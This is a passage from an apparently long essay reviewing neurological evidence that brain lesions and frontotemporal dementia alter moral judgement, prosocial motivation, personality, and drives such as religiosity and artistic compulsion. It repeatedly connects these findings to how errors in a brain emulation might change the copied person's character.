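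The contrast with ventromedial damage is also less secure than it looks. The six patients studied in 2007 agreed to 70.5% of the high-conflict acts, only about five percentage points more than McCormick's healthy men. Healthy groups evidently differ a good deal, so comparisons within a study are much more informative than comparisons between studies. None of these researchers could test their patients before the damage. A 2016 study led by Carl Craver found no shift towards prohibitions in people with amnesia, but their damage was not confined to the hippocampus, and Craver's team asked what was morally acceptable, whereas McCormick and colleagues, like Koenigs and colleagues, asked "would you", which prompts people to predict their own conduct as well as judge the case.

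### Less horror or more concern?

Koenigs and colleagues called their patients' answers utilitarian, after the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not test whether answers were utilitarian. They asked five professional philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers counted only eight of the 13 high-conflict ones as clear choices between utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers.

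Koenigs and colleagues replied by reanalysing their data with the philosophers' classification. The patients gave the utilitarian answer 71% of the time, compared with 51% for the healthy group and 49% for the other brain-damaged patients. In scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the patients accepted the harmful act only 6% of the time, about as rarely as the other groups. This deals with the complaint about classification and shows that the patients' approval of harm depended on the reason for it.

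A deeper objection is that someone may agree to shoot the sailor either because they care more about the rest of the crew or because they mind killing him less. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) points out that a yes in these dilemmas always means both breaking a rule and choosing the better outcome. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) reports that in healthy people, too, those with less empathic concern are more likely to give utilitarian answers. They probably do so because they mind the killing less, not because they care more about human welfare.

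Other results suggest that these patients mind less about harm. In a study that MIT News reported in 2010, patients with ventromedial damage read about people who tried to harm someone and failed. The patients understood the intent but did not hold these people responsible, and they judged a failed attempt more permissible than an accident that caused harm. Most people judge the opposite. A failed murder saves nobody, so concern for the greater good cannot explain this judgement. Because the patients were judging someone else's act, their answers are also better evidence of changed judgement than any answer about what they would do themselves.

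The patients do not act to maximise the general good when money is at stake, either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. Koenigs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers unusually often, at a cost to both players. They attribute the refusals to poorly controlled anger, which is a different fault from the weak social emotion behind the patients' answers to the dilemmas.

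*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews a newer set of dilemmas that could separate the possibilities more directly. The dilemmas vary whether an act does more good than harm and whether a rule forbids or requires it. This lets researchers estimate separately how much a person responds to consequences, how much they respond to rules, and how much they simply prefer to do nothing. Nobody seems to have tried these dilemmas on patients with focal lesions.

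Some evidence suggests that brain damage need not change moral judgement. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven people with this disease, which first appears as changes in personality and behaviour, and seven healthy older people. Only two of the seven dilemmas involved violating one person's rights for the greater good. The others were about whether to favour one's family over strangers, or give up one's own money to help others. Both groups made similar choices, and the patients mostly explained theirs in terms of kindness and altruism. The patients also reported more joy and less guilt than the healthy group.

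Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' utilitarian answers did not come from emotional coldness. They may be right, but the reasons people give for a choice are not always what caused it, and it is odd to feel joy while deciding whether to push someone in front of a trolley. The patients' brain deterioration was also more widespread than the damage from a single frontal lesion.

### Money and effort

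*Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino, 2013) tested what patients do with real money. In the trust game, an investor receives between €6 and €12 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Ten patients with ventromedial damage sent €5.8 on average, compared with €3.9 for ten healthy people and €3.7 for ten patients with damage elsewhere.

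When a computer chose the repayment at random, the comparison groups sent almost a euro more than they had sent to people. The usual explanation for this common finding is that people dislike being cheated as well as losing money. The ventromedial patients sent about the same amount to people and computers. They expected no more generosity from strangers than the other groups did, so they seem to have lacked this dislike of being cheated rather than become naive about other people.

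In the stranger's role, they returned €4.10 on average, compared with €5.72 for the healthy group, so they were not unusually generous. Yet they scored about the same as the healthy group on questionnaires about trusting others and repaying kindness. The difference in repayment across all three groups just missed statistical significance, but an earlier study had also found that such patients repay less. That study found no difference in how much they invested, so the high investments are less certain than the low repayments.

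A player who repays less also keeps more, so low repayments might reflect greed instead of indifference to the other person. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking participants for physical effort instead of money. It tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people, making it by far the largest of these studies. Participants could rest for one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. The credits became money, which went to the participant on half the turns and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

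The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. Even when they had chosen to work for the stranger, they squeezed hard enough only 87% of the time, compared with 95% when they worked for themselves. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases.

Lockwood and colleagues also fitted a model in which the value of an offer is its reward minus K times the square of the effort. K measures how steeply effort lowers the offer's value, and each person had one K for themselves and another for the stranger. The ventromedial patients had almost the same K for themselves as patients with damage elsewhere, but their K for the stranger was about twice as high.

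If these patients had cared more about the general good, they should have worked at least as hard for a stranger as other people did. The stakes were a few credits rather than several lives, and these were not the patients who had answered the dilemmas. Still, this is the best evidence so far that ventromedial damage reduces concern for others.

The location of the lesion predicted how the patients behaved, but its size did not. Patients with damage near the midline were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Among the ventromedial patients, those with damage less than two centimetres further out were more willing to help than the rest. An emulation with an error in this region might therefore become either more selfish or more helpful than the original, and its builders could not tell which from the size of the error alone.

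### Values or self-control?

Poor self-control does not explain these results well. The dilemmas offered no real temptation, and readers could take as long as they liked on each story. The ventromedial patients in Italy answered faster than healthy people, so they may have deliberated less, but patients with similar damage still refused to harm others for their own benefit. In the effort task, poor self-control or general apathy should also have reduced what patients earned for themselves, but those earnings did not fall. Instead, the patients changed in how much they valued another person's gain.

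That is a change in values only in one sense. As far as anyone could tell, the patients still believed what they had believed about right and wrong, but other people's interests seem to have carried less weight in their decisions. Many of them also had poor self-control. The ventromedial patients in the trust game made more errors than the others on a test of suppressing automatic responses. A relative might therefore find it hard to tell whether such a person had broken a promise on impulse or because the promise no longer mattered much to them.

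## Why does frontotemporal dementia erode social conduct before memory?

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, most often from a person's fifties onwards. Families usually notice a change in personality or manners first, whereas Alzheimer's disease, the most common dementia, usually begins with forgetfulness. Unlike damage from a stroke or an operation, which happens quickly and then stops, the damage in bvFTD starts slight and spreads for years. The early stages may therefore show how little damage is enough to change a person's character.

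### The first years

A 57-year-old shop manager with the symptoms listed in *Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia* (Piguet and Hodges, 2013) might give up his garden and stop seeing his friends. He might comment on customers' weight, spend money he does not have, tell the same joke several times in an evening and start craving sweets. He might hardly react when his brother dies. His family would not be able to say when the changes began, and he would see little wrong with himself, so his doctor would have to rely on his wife's account.

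A patient with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) might still do fairly well on formal tests. Piguet and Hodges note that the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test doctors often use to screen for dementia, is poor at detecting bvFTD.

### Six features and three levels of certainty

Doctors diagnose the disease with criteria that an international group set out in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia* (Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues, 2011). The criteria include six features, and the first four in the table below have to appear early, roughly within three years of the first symptoms. The last involves executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and suppress automatic responses.

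The table also shows how common each feature was among 110 patients at a Sydney clinic, whom Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fourteen years later*.

| Feature | What doctors look for | Share of Sydney patients |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Inappropriate behaviour, loss of manners, rash acts | 81% |
| Apathy or inertia | Loss of motivation or initiative | 89% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Less response to other people's needs, less warmth | 83% |
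| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | Repeated movements, rituals, stock phrases | 53% |
| Changes in eating | New food preferences, bingeing, putting inedible things in the mouth | 81% |
| Cognitive profile | Poor executive function, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 14.5% |

A diagnosis of *possible* bvFTD requires a progressive decline and any three of the six features. A *probable* diagnosis also requires that the patient has become less able to manage daily life, and that a scan shows shrinkage or reduced activity in the frontal lobes or the front of the temporal lobes. The diagnosis becomes *definite* if the patient also has a mutation known to cause the disease, or if a biopsy or autopsy finds the disease in brain tissue. The first three features are losses of self-control, motivation and feeling for others, so a doctor can diagnose possible bvFTD from changes in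 character alone.

To test the criteria, Rascovsky and colleagues collected the records of 176 people whose autopsies had confirmed this type of degeneration. At their first assessment, 85% met the criteria for possible bvFTD. Of the 154 with enough information, 75% met those for probable bvFTD. The previous criteria, from 1998, identified only about half, largely because they required all five core features. The doctors who rated the records knew the diagnosis, which may have made the new criteria look a little better than they are. Everyone in the sample had the disease, so the study could not measure how often the criteria wrongly identify people without it.

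*Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine hospital studies with 1,130 patients to estimate both kinds of mistake. The criteria for probable bvFTD caught 90% of true cases and wrongly included 15% of patients with other conditions. Those for possible bvFTD caught 94% but wrongly included 40%, though the 40% comes from only three studies and is very uncertain. Doctors most often confused bvFTD with Alzheimer's disease or a psychiatric disorder. Urso and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and colleagues in which about half of bvFTD patients had first received a psychiatric diagnosis. Such confusion is easy because apathy also occurs in depression, and overspending in mania.

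Piguet and Hodges describe another group of patients, almost all men, whose relatives report the same symptoms as in bvFTD but whose scans look normal. These patients do well or fairly well on tests, and they stay stable for years or improve. Some seem to have had an autistic-type personality that became a problem when their circumstances changed, and others may have a mild, lasting depression. A relative can therefore be convinced that someone has changed even though doctors can find no damage. If a wife said that an emulation was not her husband, its builders would have to take her seriously, but they could not assume that the copying had gone wrong.

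### How well does memory hold up?

Memory for events was impaired in 63% of the Sydney patients and executive function in 73%, so they poorly fit the frequent description of bvFTD as a disease that affects personality but spares memory. Eleven of the 110 had a memory problem but no executive or spatial one. Only 16 had the profile in the diagnostic criteria, which is poor executive function with relatively spared memory and spatial skills. Piguet and colleagues want to drop the requirement that memory and spatial skills be spared.

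Memory looks better preserved in the autopsy series. Of the 120 patients whose records were clear enough to judge, 89 had relatively spared memory, and 114 had executive deficits. Part of the difference from the Sydney patients is probably due to how sparing was defined. Rascovsky and colleagues asked whether a patient's memory was better than their executive function, so even a patient with a mediocre memory could qualify. The Sydney patients had also been ill for more than four years on average when the clinic first tested them. Alzheimer's disease was found in eight of the 27 Sydney patients who had autopsies, but it does not seem to explain the group's poor memory, because those eight had much the same test results and symptoms as the others.

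A few patients lose their memory first. In the autopsy series, 15 of 137 had severe amnesia early, and they tended to be older when they fell ill. Doctors had diagnosed some of them with Alzheimer's disease. These patients would rarely enter a study that recruits by behaviour, so in most samples of bvFTD, social conduct appears to decline before memory more consistently than it does.

At the other extreme, 14 of the Sydney patients had changed in behaviour but had no deficit in memory, executive function or spatial skills. They are the patients most like EVR, the accountant with the tumour. By the time the other patients reached the clinic, both their character and their intellect had suffered, though character had usually changed first.

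### Where the damage begins

Symptoms usually appear in the order in which the disease reaches different parts of the brain. Piguet and Hodges report that the inner surface and underside of the frontal lobes shrink first, followed by the tips of the temporal lobes, the hippocampus, the upper outer frontal lobes and the basal ganglia. Scans of patients early in the disease show selective shrinkage in the anterior cingulate and the front of the insula.

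These two areas belong to the salience network, which neuroscientists think picks out events that matter and directs other parts of the brain to deal with them. A man with damage to this network might see his daughter crying and feel no pull to stop what he is doing. When the disease damages the orbitofrontal cortex, it can cause the same rash decisions as focal lesions there. bvFTD usually reaches the hippocampus, and so affects memory for events, a little later, in its second wave, so it is not surprising that so many of the Sydney patients had poor memories after four years. In Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, the hippocampus and its surroundings are among the first regions damaged.

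A small study of living patients supports the link between these regions and personality. Chatzidimitriou, Sioka and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, measured blood flow in the brains of 25 people who had been ill for less than three years. A relative or friend rated each patient's personality at the time of the study and as it had been about 20 years before the illness. Patients with lower blood flow in certain frontal, temporal and limbic areas had lost more of their conscientiousness and extraversion. Their overall scores on a cognitive screening test were not significantly related to blood flow in any region. The exact locations may not replicate, because the study examined many areas in only 25 patients. Few people can also rate someone's personality of two decades ago very precisely.

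### The loss of one kind of cell

The early damage is even more selective at the cellular level, affecting von Economo neurons in the anterior cingulate and the front of the insula. UCSF (2006), the San Francisco university where much of this research took place, describes them as large, cigar-shaped cells with few branches. They are scarce elsewhere in the brain. Humans, great apes, whales and elephants all have them. Nobody knows what they do, although their location suggests a role in social emotion.

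Seeley, Carlin and colleagues (2006), in *Early frontotemporal dementia targets neurons unique to apes and humans*, counted von Economo neurons in postmortem tissue from the anterior cingulate. Seven people with frontotemporal dementia had 74% fewer of these neurons per slice of tissue than seven people without neurological disease. General loss of neurons did not account for the difference, and many of the surviving von Economo neurons were misshapen. Five people with Alzheimer's disease had normal numbers, even though their tissue was full of the protein tangles typical of the disease.

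*Von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia* (Santillo, Nilsson and Englund, 2013) confirmed the loss in a larger study of 21 people with bvFTD. For every 10,000 neighbouring neurons, people without dementia had about 500 von Economo neurons and the patients had about 230. The 13 patients whose brains had shrunk least had only about 190, probably because von Economo neurons die first and their neighbours die later, which raises the ratio again in advanced cases.

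This suggests that a brain can lose most of one kind of cell before it visibly shrinks much. That is an inference, because each brain was examined only after death and nobody has tracked this loss in a living patient. Santillo and colleagues acknowledge that people who die with little shrinkage may have a different form of the disease. Even the people with the mildest cases in their study had been ill enough to be diagnosed with dementia.

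Whether the loss of these cells causes the change in conduct is much less certain. *The severity of behavioural symptoms in FTD is linked to the loss* compared larger groups of people according to the protein that had built up in their brains. It found fewer von Economo neurons in people with deposits of TDP-43 or FUS, but no significant loss in 24 people with deposits of tau. Patients with fewer von Economo neurons tended to have worse behavioural symptoms early on, but so did patients with fewer of a group of neighbouring neurons that share a particular receptor component. The vulnerable population is therefore wider than a single cell type.

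*The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease* points out that von Economo neurons make up only 1–2% of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate, too few to explain how badly the region shrinks. Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022) found no selective loss of these cells in a form of Alzheimer's disease that mainly affects behaviour (*The behavioral variant of Alzheimer's disease does not show a selective loss*), so a person's conduct can evidently deteriorate without such a loss.

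An error confined to a rare type of cell could matter in an emulation. If modellers gave one type of neuron the wrong properties, every neuron of that type would be wrong, even if the model's wiring were accurate. Von Economo neurons would be an easy type to get wrong, since nobody knows how they normally behave. We can't tell from the patients what that error alone would do, because their other neurons were already diseased.

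### Breaking the law

Criminal records and caregivers' reports measure conduct more concretely than ratings of empathy do. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the medical records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco. According to a summary by the medical news site MDedge, 37.4% of the 171 patients with bvFTD had committed an offence, compared with 7.7% of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. The bvFTD patients had stolen, trespassed, made sexual advances, urinated in public and broken traffic laws. Those with Alzheimer's disease more often committed traffic offences caused by their cognitive problems. Alzforum's *When Frontotemporal Dementia Leads to Crime* adds that the misconduct was sometimes the first clear sign of frontotemporal dementia, but tended to come later in Alzheimer's disease.

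Medical notes omit offences that nobody mentioned to the doctor. In *Guilty by suspicion* (2013), Diehl-Schmid and colleagues asked caregivers directly and found offences in 54% of 32 patients with bvFTD and 12% of 33 with Alzheimer's disease. In *Criminal minds in dementia* (2025), Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo combined 14 studies and found similar average rates, about 53% for bvFTD and 12% for Alzheimer's disease. They defined criminal behaviour broadly, and most of the offences were minor. Most of the patients who offended had no earlier record.

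Doctors diagnose bvFTD partly from bad behaviour, which must inflate the difference somewhat. But *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* cites a later Swedish study, also led by Liljegren, in which autopsies had confirmed the diagnoses. The rates in that study were 42% for frontotemporal dementia and 14.9% for Alzheimer's disease. Offenders with frontotemporal dementia were also more likely to offend again. Patients without tau deposits, who are broadly the ones who lose their von Economo neurons, were much more likely to have offended than patients with deposits. The findings on offending and neuron loss come from different groups of patients, so the match is only suggestive.

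The disease does not make people especially violent, and Liljegren's doctoral thesis reports that physical aggression was more common in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. In a national study of Finnish police records, people with frontotemporal dementia broke the law more often than the general population in the four years before their diagnosis, but not afterwards. Closer supervision, growing apathy and disability may help explain the change. The bookkeeper who starts taking petty cash is therefore a fair example of an offender in the early years of bvFTD, when she might still be at work and nobody suspects that she is ill.

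### Is it still the same person?

Some patients astonish their families without doing anything criminal or unkind. In *Neuroanatomy of the Self*, Bruce Miller, William Seeley and colleagues (2001) reviewed the records of 72 people with frontotemporal dementia and found seven whose political or religious outlook, social values or style of dress had changed dramatically. One was an estate agent who had worn designer clothes and loved French food. She began wearing cheap clothes and gaudy beads, eating fast food and asking strangers what their clothes had cost. Another, a lifelong conservative, began campaigning for animal rights and came to hate conservatives.

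In six of the seven patients, the damage was worst in the frontal lobe of the non-dominant hemisphere, usually the right. Seven cases are too few to establish that this region maintains a person's outlook, and people without dementia also change their politics and the way they dress. Such a transformation is uncommon even in this disease. Most patients develop apathy and lose empathy, but only about one in ten in this sample acquired a strikingly new outlook.

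In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which paralyses the body but often leaves the mind largely intact. The relatives answered questions about the patient's identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger and whether they felt they still knew who the patient was. They also reported how much the patient had changed in moral traits, memory, personality and other respects.

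Strohminger and Nichols found that relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in identity, and relatives of people with ALS saw the least. Across the three diseases they studied, moral change was the strongest predictor of whether the patient seemed to be a different person. They detected no effect of memory loss after accounting for the other changes. Relationships had also deteriorated more when the patient no longer seemed the same.

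The main weakness is that the same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity. A wife whose husband has become cold to her may be hurt enough to judge him harshly on both. This worry applies less to the comparison between diseases, because a doctor rather than the relative made the diagnosis. The relatives also described how the patient seemed to them, which cannot settle whether he really was the same person. For example, a family may blame the man himself for his coldness while attributing his forgetfulness to the illness.

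If an emulation has to convince the people who knew the original, however, their impression is what counts. Going by these answers, a family would more readily accept a copy that had forgotten a few holidays than one that remembered them all but no longer cared about the people who were there. The patients had mostly changed for the worse, so the survey is a poor guide to whether a family would object to a copy kinder than the original.

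## Can damage create new drives and convictions?

The estate agent who took to gaudy beads and the conservative who took up animal rights seem to have gained enthusiasms as well as lost inhibitions. Weaker restraint can explain why a bookkeeper steals, since most people want more money, but it explains less well why someone would start writing for eight hours a day. Neurologists have described such new drives and beliefs mainly in two diseases that affect the temporal lobes, epilepsy and frontotemporal dementia.

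### Geschwind syndrome

In temporal lobe epilepsy, seizures start in one or both temporal lobes. *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy* (Waxman and Geschwind, 1975) described changes that many of these patients showed between seizures. Their sexual behaviour changed, they became more religious, and they wrote or drew at length, sometimes compulsively. Doctors now call the pattern Geschwind syndrome and the compulsive writing hypergraphia. *Hypergraphia in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Kalamangalam, 2009) describes a 44-year-old woman who spent much of her waking time in hospital writing a letter to her husband. When she went home, the letter was 29 pages long, with writing in all the margins, and still unfinished.

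Norman Geschwind described the traits more fully in *Behavioural changes in temporal lobe epilepsy* (1979). Patients became absorbed in philosophical, moral or religious questions, often more than their education would suggest. Some converted, while others argued earnestly for having no religion. Their interest in sex usually fell, and some were irritable. Geschwind avoided the word "disorder" because many of them managed well and had never been in hospital or in trouble with the police. He thought their emotional life had deepened, which is nearly the opposite of the coldness that relatives report in bvFTD.

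David Bear and Paul Fedio tried to measure the pattern in *Quantitative Analysis of Interictal Behavior in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (1977). They compared people whose epilepsy began in one temporal lobe with healthy people and with patients with neuromuscular disorders. Each participant answered a questionnaire on 18 traits, and an observer answered an equivalent one about them. The people with epilepsy described themselves as humourless, dependent and obsessional. Observers distinguished them partly by their roundabout, over-detailed speech and their philosophical interests. But neither comparison group included people with another kind of epilepsy or a psychiatric illness, so the study could not show that the profile was specific to temporal lobe epilepsy.

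Others made those comparisons with Bear and Fedio's questionnaire. In 1982 Dan Mungas found that it did not distinguish people with temporal lobe epilepsy from psychiatric patients, and in 1984 Ernst Rodin and Stephen Schmaltz found that it did not reliably distinguish people with temporal lobe epilepsy from people with other epilepsies. A high score may therefore be a sign of psychological trouble in general.

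An earlier negative study, from 1962, had found "behaviour disorder" just as common in other hospital patients. Geschwind pointed out that its researchers had not looked for the traits he described and had classed 88% of the comparison patients as disordered, which left little room for a difference. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the later studies, which used a questionnaire written to detect those traits. In 1999 a supplement to the journal *Neurology* carried articles on both sides. *Evidence supporting the temporal lobe epilepsy personality syndrome* (Blumer, 1999) defended the syndrome but called the changes subtle in most patients.

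The traits do not always occur together, either. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* (2023) sorted patients' symptoms into clusters. One cluster combined hypergraphia with compulsive puzzles, solitaire and excessive attention to detail, but reduced interest in sex was not a strong part of it. The individual traits are probably real in some patients, but the evidence that they form a single syndrome is much weaker.

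Researchers lack good figures for the lasting traits, and the best estimates are for religious experiences around the time of a seizure. *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* (Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 0.4% and 3.1% of people with focal epilepsy, which starts in one part of the brain, have such experiences during seizures. About 1.3% of all people with epilepsy have them afterwards, as do 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy. These figures may be somewhat low, because systematic questionnaires produce higher rates than waiting for patients to mention them.

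*Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (2015) describes a man who became intensely religious after missing his medication and returned to his usual self when he resumed it. The timing suggests that seizure activity can cause religious fervour. However, his character did not change permanently.

### Stronger links and released regions

Geschwind reached his explanation largely by elimination. Drugs were an unlikely cause, because patients often showed the traits at their first visit, and people who took the same drugs for other epilepsies rarely did. Missing tissue was also unlikely, because removing more of the temporal lobe often helped. The severity of the traits also had little to do with how often patients had seizures.

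That left the abnormal patch of tissue itself, which discharges in brief bursts even between seizures. Geschwind compared it to an electrode that stimulates the limbic system, a group of regions, including the amygdala, that give events their emotional importance. In animals, repeated weak stimulation of the amygdala makes its response grow and can eventually cause a seizure, an effect called kindling. If the patch does something similar in a person, it could strengthen the links between what they perceive and feel. A chance remark might then seem important enough to record in full, and a question about God might seem urgent. Bear called this "sensory-limbic hyperconnection". It would explain both the writing and the religion, but Geschwind knew of no controlled study of treatment that could test it, and the syndrome itself is in dispute.

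A different explanation, called release, is that brain regions partly inhibit one another, so when one fails, another may become more active. Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues (2025), in *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy*, tested this in 22 patients whose disease had mainly damaged the front of the right temporal lobe. In a network of frontal and parietal regions that the disease had largely spared, activity in the different regions rose and fell together more closely than in 48 healthy people. Patients in whom this coupling was stronger tended to have more consuming fixed interests (a correlation of 0.63).

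No standard test for those interests exists, so the team had to score them from 0 to 4 using old case notes. The correlation also doesn't show whether the stronger coupling drives the hobby or practising the hobby strengthens the coupling.

In an emulation, modellers could produce something like Geschwind's mechanism by making the connections between perceptual and emotional regions too strong. If they modelled an inhibitory pathway, like that of the fly's APL neuron, as excitatory, the effect would be closer to release from inhibition. Neither error would remove anything from the model, so a check for missing parts would not detect them.

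### New artists

In the 1990s Bruce Miller and colleagues described patients who took up art, or became better at it, as frontotemporal dementia set in. According to *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026), Miller's group thought that damage to the front of the temporal lobes and the orbitofrontal cortex had released visual areas further back. The group also acknowledged that these patients made their art compulsively.

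The best-known artist of this kind is Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist. *Much Madness is Divinest Sense* (Potter, 2008) recounts that she taught physics and chemistry, brought up four children and then became a cell biologist. At 46 she left her job to nurse her son after a car accident. He recovered unexpectedly quickly, but she did not return to work. Over the following years she developed an intense drive to paint. In *Unravelling Boléro* (1994), she turned Maurice Ravel's orchestral piece into rows of upright coloured shapes, one for each bar, with taller shapes for louder bars.

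Some years later Adams began to lose her speech to primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease of the brain's language regions. William Seeley and colleagues reported in 2008 that parts of her left frontal lobe and neighbouring areas had degenerated severely, while areas at the back of the right hemisphere had more grey matter and blood flow than normal. It is uncertain whether Ravel had the same disease, as writers often say. He lost his command of language and music, but Darvesh, Cash and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive amusia and aphasia*, note that an operation in 1937 found no cause and that there was no post-mortem evidence to settle the diagnosis.

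In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023), Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues searched the records of 689 patients with frontotemporal dementia or related diseases for new artistic skills, much greater artistic output or a change of artistic style. They found 17 such people, or 2.5%. Eight of them were among the 120 patients with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, who gradually lose the meanings of words. The rate was 6.7% in that group and about 1.6% in everyone else. In four of the 17, the artistic change began before any other symptom.

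Medical notes may omit a patient's hobbies, so the true rate could be higher. But the study did not establish how many healthy people take up painting in their sixties, and some of the 17 might have done so anyway. The higher rate in the semantic variant is harder to explain by retirement.

The evidence that release made them artists is weak. The 17 had lost tissue in much the same places as 51 matched patients who had not taken up art. Friedberg and colleagues used a network map to look for a visual area that the damage might have released, and found one in all 17, but also in 45 of the 51. In one woman, scans taken 14 months apart showed that activity in this area had risen by the time she started to paint. Friedberg and colleagues suspect that the disease releases visual areas in many patients, but that only those with some latent talent or an encouraging household take up art.

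A stronger urge to make things does not mean greater creativity. Souza, Volle and colleagues (2009), in *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia*, tested 17 patients with the frontal form of the disease against 17 healthy people, and their later paper on the subject reported poor creativity. An emulation with a similar fault might spend all day painting but be no better at it than its original.

### Religion, pigs and timetables

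Religious preoccupation has a similar reputation in frontotemporal dementia that begins in the right temporal lobe. Ulugut, Younes and colleagues (2025) write in *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance* that doctors once thought this symptom almost enough on its own to identify this form of the disease. The idea came from case reports and from doctors who already had Geschwind syndrome in mind.

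In a larger collection of 360 patients, 78% had rigid habits or preoccupations, of which their doctors supplied 505 examples. The most common were time and schedules (21%), food (17%) and puzzles or computer games (12%). Religion accounted for only 3%, and writing and art for 2% each. Strong fixations are therefore typical of the disease, but religious ones are uncommon. *Semantic dementia* (2024) nevertheless reports that intensified belief is more common in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease.

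Some patients build an outlook around the new interest. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* (Ohm, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) describes a man in his late sixties who was losing the meanings of words and became fixated on pigs. He admired their intelligence and sensitivity, collected pictures and figurines of them, and gave these to people while explaining his ideas. He adopted the motto "keep looking up" because he believed that a pig can look up and down but not sideways.

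Their other patient, a 57-year-old woman with a nursing degree, became devoted to positivity and spirituality. She got a tattoo of a positive slogan, took cheerful messages to strangers, made many devotional crafts and wrote a book on positivity that lost her a lot of money. She scored 30 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination at her first visit, although more detailed tests showed problems with planning and naming.

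### Were the interests there before?

Lost restraint could still explain some of these cases. A man who starts painting after brain damage may have wanted to paint for decades but been too busy, or too embarrassed by the results. If so, there should be traces of the interest, such as old sketchbooks or an evening class he dropped, and something identifiable that held him back. If the drive was new, he would have shown no interest in painting before the damage, even with free afternoons and a box of paints at home.

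By this standard, the 17 artists are a mixture. Seven had shown an earlier interest in some kind of art and two were already artists, so the disease may have freed or amplified an existing interest or ability. The interest appeared to be new in the other eight, but they may have had an earlier one that nobody mentioned to a doctor. Adams had long loved music and the arts, and she had already left the laboratory because of an upheaval in her family.

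A less dramatic possibility is that patients turn to whatever the disease has left them able to understand. *Prosopagnosia, Other Specific Cognitive Deficits, and Behavioral Symptoms* (2022) cites a proposal that right temporal damage draws people towards words and numbers, as in diaries and card games, while left temporal damage draws them towards bright colours and objects. This might explain why a patient chooses sudoku, but it hardly explains why he does it for hours.

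Relatives' memories are a poor way to decide between these explanations, because once a woman has become devout, her family may more readily recall earlier signs of faith. Observations made before the change are better evidence. *Frontal lobe and religiousness* (Viana, Silva and colleagues, 2009) includes one. An 84-year-old woman fell and bruised both frontal lobes, and two weeks later she began going to a spiritist centre every day. A member of the research team had been her psychotherapist for four months before the fall and confirmed that she had changed. But a bad fall at 84 might turn anyone's thoughts to religion, and four months of therapy might not have revealed an earlier interest in it. Dated diaries, accounts and letters would be better evidence. The best would be ratings of many healthy people's interests and values, collected years before some of them fell ill.

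Whether damage creates new drives or only releases old ones matters less for fidelity than it might seem, because the way a person ranks his desires is also part of his character. Suppose a man wanted to paint but put the family business first for thirty years. A copy of him that gave up the business to paint would have a different character, even if the wish to paint was old.

### Why it can look like growth

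Families notice when someone becomes cold or starts to steal, but a new faith or artistic pursuit is easier to welcome, partly because healthy people also convert and take up painting in middle age. The person is often energetic and can give reasons for the change. The man with the pigs had been low and tearful, and his mood improved after the fixation began. Blumer reports that even clinicians had described the serious, highly ethical manner of some people with epilepsy as a "positive personality change".

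Didic and colleagues let Ana, a doctor, tell much of the story of her husband Patrick, a physiotherapist who changed at 53. He talked endlessly, made sexual jokes and neglected himself, and soon after his diagnosis one of his patients accused him of inappropriate behaviour. He also gathered shells and scraps of metal, some from around the bins, and sewed or glued them onto hats, shoes and jackets. Ana found the results strangely beautiful and came to feel that he had escaped the "tyranny of normality". She may be right that the art was good for him and kept him close to his family. But it came from the same illness as the rest of his behaviour, and someone who saw only the art would have had a very incomplete idea of what was happening to him.

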